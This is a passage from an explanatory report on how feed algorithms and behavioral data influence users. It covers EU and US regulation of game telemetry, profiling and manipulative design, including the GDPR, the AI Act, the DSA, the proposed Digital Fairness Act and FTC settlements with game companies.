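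These results are reassuring about what happens when a platform changes its feed for a few months. They don't show that years of ranking had no effect, because people may keep opinions they have already formed. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the 2020 election to reduce untrustworthy news, so the standard feed may have been less harmful during the experiment than at other times.

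In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025), 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, installed a browser extension that moved posts hostile to democracy or the other party up or down their feeds. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The extension identified hostile posts by their content, so it did not need data on what would provoke a particular person.

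*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, helps explain why earlier experiments found so little. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved answers on several political questions in a conservative direction, by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. It did not significantly change which party they supported or how they felt about the other side. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it.

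The algorithm had shown people more posts from conservative activists, and some users had started following those activists. These users kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. An experiment that only turns ranking off can therefore miss an influence that ranking has already had.

This study is the best evidence so far that a feed can change political opinions, and it suggests how the change might last. It is weaker evidence that the effect depends on personal data, because Gauthier and colleagues did not compare X's algorithm with one that promoted the same activists to everybody, which would have required no individual logs.

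## Laws on behavioral data and manipulative design

Researchers have not settled how much of a company's influence comes from personal data and how much from design, but lawmakers already regulate both. Some rules limit what companies may record or infer about their users. Others apply to the models companies train, the screens they build, or the foreign owners and buyers who might obtain their data. The rules on collection are older and broader than those on design, which are changing quickly.

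### Collection and profiling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 to any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis for each use of this data. For telemetry, it can ask for consent or show that it needs the data to fulfill its contract with the player. It can also claim a "legitimate interest", but only if the use is necessary and the player's interests do not outweigh it.

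Data protection law may still cover a log after names are removed. *Recommendations and best practices for data protection in video games* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats data as personal if they distinguish one player from others and let the game treat that player differently. One example is the characteristic rhythm of a player's sniper headshots. This reading fits the evidence that a few minutes of play can identify someone among thousands.

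The guidance also covers inferences about players, such as whether someone is impulsive with money or has a health condition. The AEPD warns that a lender could use a "financial risk factor" calculated from play to refuse someone a loan, but it does not cite a case of this happening.

A complaint against the French publisher Ubisoft could test how much ordinary telemetry the GDPR allows. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed it for a man who bought *Far Cry Primal*, a single-player game, and could not start it without going online and logging in (*Like to play alone?*, 2025). When he asked for his data, Ubisoft sent him a unique identifier and records of when he had started and stopped playing. He then examined the game's internet traffic and found 150 connections in 10 minutes to outside servers, including those of Google, Amazon and the software company Datadog. The number of connections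 does not measure how much personal data they carried.

Ubisoft told the complainant that it checks at launch whether a player owns the game. noyb replies that the shop where he bought it had already confirmed this, and that a hidden offline option shows the game can run without the data. noyb argues that because he never consented, Ubisoft would have to show that collecting the data was necessary. The group asked Austria's regulator to order the company to delete the data and suggested a fine, which it calculated could reach €92 million. Ubisoft said it was looking into the complaint, according to Twogpedia's *Ubisoft Cornered* (2025). The regulator does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026.

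Start and stop times are among the most useful inputs for predicting churn, so a decision in noyb's favor could affect much of how studios predict retention. Studios could still ask players for permission.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, and they are still pending. Under the proposal, data would be personal only for an organization that could reasonably be expected to identify the person. An analytics firm that receives logs with user numbers might then fall outside the law, while the studio that sent them would still be covered. This would fit poorly with the AEPD's approach, because a game can single someone out without knowing who they are. The proposal would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI if they provide safeguards such as a right to object.

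The United States has no equivalent federal law for adults, but its children's privacy rule requires services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information, with some exceptions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most changes. Companies now need a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's data to others, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated that disclosing data to train AI is not integral, so a parent can let a child play a game without allowing the studio to pass the logs to an AI developer.

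The separate consent requirement does not apply to a studio that trains its own model. The FTC proposed restricting how companies use children's data to prompt children to return, for example through notifications, but left this out of the final rule. The rule does prohibit companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

### Consent from a problem gambler

A British case raises the question of whether someone with a gambling problem can validly consent to the use of their data. A man known as RTM sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *RTM (Respondent/Claimant) v Bonne Terre Limited and another (Appellants/Defendants)* (2026) outlines his claim that the company's profiling and personalized marketing had fueled his addiction. In January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favor, finding that he had taken deliberate steps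 that indicated consent, but that his gambling problem had impaired his choice too much for the consent to be valid.

The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on April 21, 2026. According to the court's summary of its judgment, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), a company must prove that the person did something that clearly signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. These tests are objective, so the company does not have to prove what the person was thinking. The person's vulnerability and the company's knowledge of it are irrelevant to whether the person consented. The court also rejected the trial judge's conclusion that profiling RTM for marketing was necessarily unlawful.

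Some room for argument remains. SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* notes that a person's capacity still matters, even though vulnerability does not. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks other remarks in the judgment may allow a different kind of challenge. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that the court granted RTM permission to appeal in part on September 28, 2026. One issue he has raised is whether consent has a subjective element.

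An objective test has a practical advantage, because a company can't investigate the state of mind of every customer who clicks "accept". But a betting company can estimate from its logs which customers probably have a gambling problem. Under the Court of Appeal's ruling, such an estimate doesn't affect whether their consent is valid. Gambling regulators can still require the company to act on such estimates, so vulnerable customers depend more on gambling rules than on privacy law.

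### Deleting a model

Deleting a log does not remove what a model has learned from it, so the FTC has sometimes required companies to delete models as well. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without parents' permission. The education company Edmodo accepted a similar requirement in 2023.

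European regulators can also order a company to erase a model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these regulators together, confirmed this in a December 2024 opinion, but added that if a model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the company trained it unlawfully. This exception could cover the most valuable part of a behavioral model, because a policy that has learned which offers work on tired players may reveal nothing about any individual player.

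Deletion is most effective when a single company uses a model for a single purpose. A behavioral foundation model is harder to remove because other models depend on it. Tencent, for example, added one model's summaries of its users to five advertising models. If a regulator ordered a company in that position to delete only the original model, the advertising models would retain much of what the original had learned. If the company had shared the summaries, the regulator would also have to trace them to other businesses.

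The surest way to remove some people's data from a model is to retrain it without that data, which can be expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) describes a cheaper method, in which a company divides its users among several models, trains each one separately and combines their predictions. With 20 models, the company has to retrain only one to remove one user. But if 60 randomly chosen users ask for deletion at once, it will have to retrain about 19. An order to remove all children's data would probably affect every model. The company also has to choose this method before it starts training.

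A studio can keep some of the benefit of unlawfully used data even after deleting all the data and the models trained on it. If it unlawfully uses children's logs to find out which purchase screen sells best, it can delete the logs and the model and still use the screen. To take away that advantage, a regulator would also have to order the studio to change the design.

### Consent through a settings page

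Some companies train AI on players' data unless players opt out. TechSpot reports that the January 2026 privacy policy for *Genshin Impact*, a free game from the Chinese company HoYoverse, allows the company to use players' input to "train and improve the model that we use to provide our Services". Players can opt out in the settings without affecting their game. The company also removed a clause about processing voice chat. According to TechSpot, this left players uncertain about which data the company's AI systems use.

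Under the GDPR, leaving such a setting on doesn't amount to consent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not consent, because the user has not actively agreed. A company that relies on an opt-out needs another legal basis, such as legitimate interests. The default matters a great deal, as the Chilean test of cookie banners showed. Opting out later may not affect a model already trained on the player's data.

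Platforms may leave legal compliance to the studios that use their services. Kongregate, which hosts games by many developers, lets them train AI on data from their own games but makes them responsible for having a legal basis and informing players. Kongregate may itself use "anonymized or aggregated" gameplay data for AI, though removing names from logs does not always make them anonymous.

The law firm Linklaters advises studios that AI can be very effective at offering players purchases at the right time. It also lists safeguards that regulators have recommended, including regular updates on spending and a chance to object to personalized offers. This choice is more useful than a general setting about "improving services", because players can tell what they are refusing.

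### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To enforce the main ban, in Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish that:

- an AI system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or effect was to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
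- people made a decision that they would not otherwise have made;
- this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The company does not have to intend the harm. This matters for systems trained by reinforcement learning, which could learn a manipulative tactic that nobody at the company thought of.

The third condition is close to a legal definition of uplift, so an A/B test could provide the evidence. In the hypothetical test of starter-pack screens, the pushiest design caused ten extra purchases per 1,000 players, although no one could identify which buyers would otherwise have refused. The ban also covers effects on groups, so a regulator might not need to identify those buyers.

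Significant harm would often be harder to prove. An extra $3 purchase hardly qualifies, nor do the 82 seconds that the most effective chatbot farewell added, but hundreds of purchases by one person with little money might. The ban also applies only to AI systems, so it would not cover a fixed screen a designer drew by hand.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. A regulator does not have to show that the system used a deceptive technique, but must still prove that it distorted behavior and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. A system that learned to send bonuses to gamblers in debt could plausibly fall under this ban.

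### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), another EU law, prohibits deceptive and manipulative interfaces on online platforms, which are services that publish users' content. It can therefore apply to a video feed or a game store but not to an ordinary puzzle game. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the prohibition also excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or EU consumer law.

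Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of their feed that is not based on profiling, and must assess and reduce risks to the public. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) describes addictive design as one of those risks. In early 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the law. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law*, the Commission believes that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll put users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. The finding also covered TikTok's personalized recommendations, so the case concerns data as well as design. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

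The Commission gives more detailed guidance on children. It advises turning off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default, and giving more weight to what children say they want than to what their behavior suggests, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The last recommendation would reduce the role of telemetry in choosing what children see.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the DSA's scope and enforcement are not enough to prevent harm from manipulative and addictive design, and call for an ambitious new consumer law.

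### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed such a law, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

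| Practice | Rule for adults | Rule for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Paid virtual currencies | Show prices in real money | Also off unless a parent approves |
| Paid loot boxes | Show the odds and let players turn boxes off | Banned |
| Paying to win or progress | No specific ban | Banned |
| Features that encourage compulsive use | Provide an off switch | Off unless a parent approves |
| Ads based on profiling | Banned if they use sensitive data, such as health | Banned |
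| Personalized prices based on profiling | Banned if likely to harm vulnerable people | Banned if likely to cause harm |

The ban on ads that use sensitive data would protect people of any age. The other rules on profiling would apply only if a company knows "with reasonable certainty" that someone is a minor or, for prices, a minor or a vulnerable person. Companies would not have to collect more data to find out, which spares studios from investigating their players but also gives them a reason to avoid learning who is protected.

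The proposal would also prohibit all traders from using manipulative interfaces and ban ten specific tricks in all circumstances. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, and could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that a change to the definitions would explicitly count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This could matter as much as the bans, because regulators could then more easily apply consumer law to designs that take people's time without selling them anything.

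Much of the criticism from consumer advocates concerns the off switch for attention-maximizing features. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital-rights group EDRi, fears another round of confusing menus like those for cookies. In the public consultation, 58 percent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off until a user chose them. Those respondents may not be typical, but the experiments on defaults support her main point that most people will probably never use the switch.

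Commentators also disagree about how the proposal treats vulnerable people. Under the proposal, a practice aimed at them could be unfair if it exploited a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high, since tiredness or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favored a wider ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which the proposal omits. The German journalist Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, likewise considers the proposal too lenient on both addictive design and personalized advertising.

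### American cases against game companies

The United States relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which the FTC applies case by case. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $520 million, of which $275 million was a penalty for violating children's privacy rules and $245 million was for refunds to players. The FTC alleged that confusing and inconsistent buttons led people to buy items by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. The settlement required Epic to get clear consent before charging players and to turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers.

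In January 2025, HoYoverse agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC allegations that it misled players about their chances of winning rare prizes in *Genshin Impact* and hid the real cost behind several virtual currencies. The settlement requires it to disclose the odds and exchange rates, let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, and get a parent's consent before selling them to anyone under 16. It also had to delete data it had collected from children under 13 unless their parents agreed to let it keep the data.

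The purchase-screen and loot-box claims did not depend on a detailed profile of any player, which supports the view that design can cause harm without one. The settlements bind only these two companies, but other companies can take them as a warning about what the FTC may pursue. Settlement payments have to be large to deter the maker of a game as successful as *Fortnite*, which earned more than $9 billion in 2018 and 2019.

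### Foreign access to players' data

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted transfers of large amounts of sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies linked to them. It bans selling such data and allows some agreements with suppliers, employees and investors only if they meet security requirements. The rule covers, for example, precise location data from more than 1,000 devices, biometric data on more than 1,000 people, and certain combinations of identifiers, such as device and account numbers, for more than 100,000 people.

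A list of someone's moves in a game is not one of the protected categories. The definition of biometric data includes a person's gait and typing patterns, but only if they are enrolled in a system that recognizes people. Raw movement recordings from a virtual reality headset might therefore fall outside the definition, although a researcher could use them to identify players. The rule binds Americans and American companies, so it may do little about a foreign studio that collects data directly from players' phones.

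The buyout of Electronic Arts (EA) shows another gap. In September 2025, the company agreed to a $55 billion buyout led by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, with the investment firms Silver Lake and Affinity Partners. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Elizabeth Warren warned that Saudi ownership could lead to surveillance, propaganda and censorship. Saudi Arabia is not on the Justice Department's list, so the rule would not stop its fund from obtaining EA's data. A separate government committee can place conditions on foreign acquisitions, such as limits on who can see personal data, but it works confidentially, so outsiders can't easily tell whether players are protected.

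The danger depends on which data the owner wants. Names, payments, private messages and locations would be much more useful than a record of missed shots for finding a critic of the Saudi government. Limits on data transfers would not stop an owner from influencing players through what the games show and which messages they allow, because that doesn't require individual profiles.

### Whether rules change what people do

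China has set some of the strictest limits on how long minors can play online games. From November 2019, people under 18 could play for no more than 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 limits using telemetry from more than 7 billion hours of play in games made with Unity's software. They found no credible evidence that heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week, became less common. After the limits began, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to play heavily in any given week. The researchers had decided in advance that only a doubling would be practically meaningful, so they did not conclude that the rule had increased heavy play. An analysis of the 2021 change also found no reduction.

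The result casts doubt on whether the limits worked but doesn't prove that they had no effect on minors, because the logs did not include players' ages. Suppose minors owned 20 percent of the heavily used accounts and the rule halved the number of those minors' accounts. The total would fall by only 10 percent, and an increase among adults could hide the drop. The data also came from only part of the market. Larger companies such as Tencent, which checked players' identities and sometimes their faces, may have enforced the limits better. According to a 2022 Chinese industry report, more than 75 percent of minors played less than three hours a week, but the industry had a strong interest in showing that the problem was under control.

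Bans on manipulative designs can also fail if nobody enforces them. Belgium has treated paid loot boxes as illegal gambling since 2018. Leon Xiao (2023) examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there and found that 82 still made money from random rewards. To enforce a rule that covers every game in a country, someone has to check thousands of games, including many from foreign studios that update their products every few weeks.

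### What regulation should target

If companies' power comes from personal data, regulators should focus on data collection and profiling. EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) takes this view and argues that the Digital Fairness Act must address the profiling behind manipulative interfaces as well as the interfaces themselves. Data limits would matter most where personal records make a large difference, such as in shopping recommendations or marketing to people with gambling problems. They would do little about a purchase screen chosen by A/B test, because the company only needs to count the buyers for each version.

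Strict limits on collection would also make it harder to match players fairly, detect cheating and help problem gamblers. Limiting how companies use the data would avoid some of these problems. A studio could keep match results to find equal opponents but not to decide when to offer a discount. The GDPR already restricts the reuse of data for incompatible purposes, but an outsider can't easily check whether a studio complies when it uses one database for both matchmaking and discounts.

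If design matters most, bans on specific designs are a more natural response. They protect even players the company knows nothing about, and an inspector can often find a violation by opening the game. But a company that keeps running tests may discover a trick that isn't banned. A general ban on manipulation can cover new tricks, but someone then has to decide which designs are manipulative, and Bogliacino and colleagues found that the same technique can lead people to a better or worse choice.

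The games industry strongly opposes the proposed EU rules. Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) reports a joint statement in which two European trade bodies argue that the law would cripple the industry and leave players with fewer games. They also fear it would undermine existing protections such as age ratings, parental controls and spending tools. Petrov's *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows how many games would count as aimed at minors. A broad definition could force studios to redesign games played mostly by adults.

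Some evidence supports the general concern about costs. Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's store to leave and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have depended on data practices that the law was meant to stop, but the researchers concluded that consumers also lost useful products. The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act and related measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That figure is uncertain because it depends on the value assigned to an hour that someone later regrets.

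The technology trade group CCIA argues that the EU should enforce its existing laws instead of duplicating them (Peters, 2026, *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*). Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive designs. But regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex assessments, and the designs have continued to spread. A short list of banned practices seems a reasonable solution for well-known tricks.

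If people are usually hard to influence, broad restrictions may do more harm than they prevent, and regulators should first find out which practices have large effects. Companies already have much of the evidence in their A/B tests. The DSA allows approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to the public, but this doesn't cover most game studios.

Access to experiments would help regulators whichever of the three views is right. They could compare a system that uses personal data with one that doesn't, or check whether a new purchase screen increased refunds as well as sales. They could also use the results to prove, as the AI Act requires, that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made. Ordinary logs would be less useful because they don't show uplift.

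Companies could reasonably object that audits might expose trade secrets or players' data. Regulators could reduce both risks by inspecting totals for each version of a design and keeping commercial details confidential. A harder problem is that a company might stop collecting data that could be used against it, such as whether buyers regret a purchase, and would then have no such records to hand over.

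Regulators could require the largest companies to survey a small random sample of users after major design changes. If a game has a million buyers a month, a 1 percent sample would include 10,000 people. Even if only a fifth replied, the studio could estimate the share of respondents who were glad they had bought something to within about two percentage points. People who regret a purchase might be more or less likely to reply, but comparing replies from players who were randomly shown different screens would still give regulators better evidence than sales figures alone.
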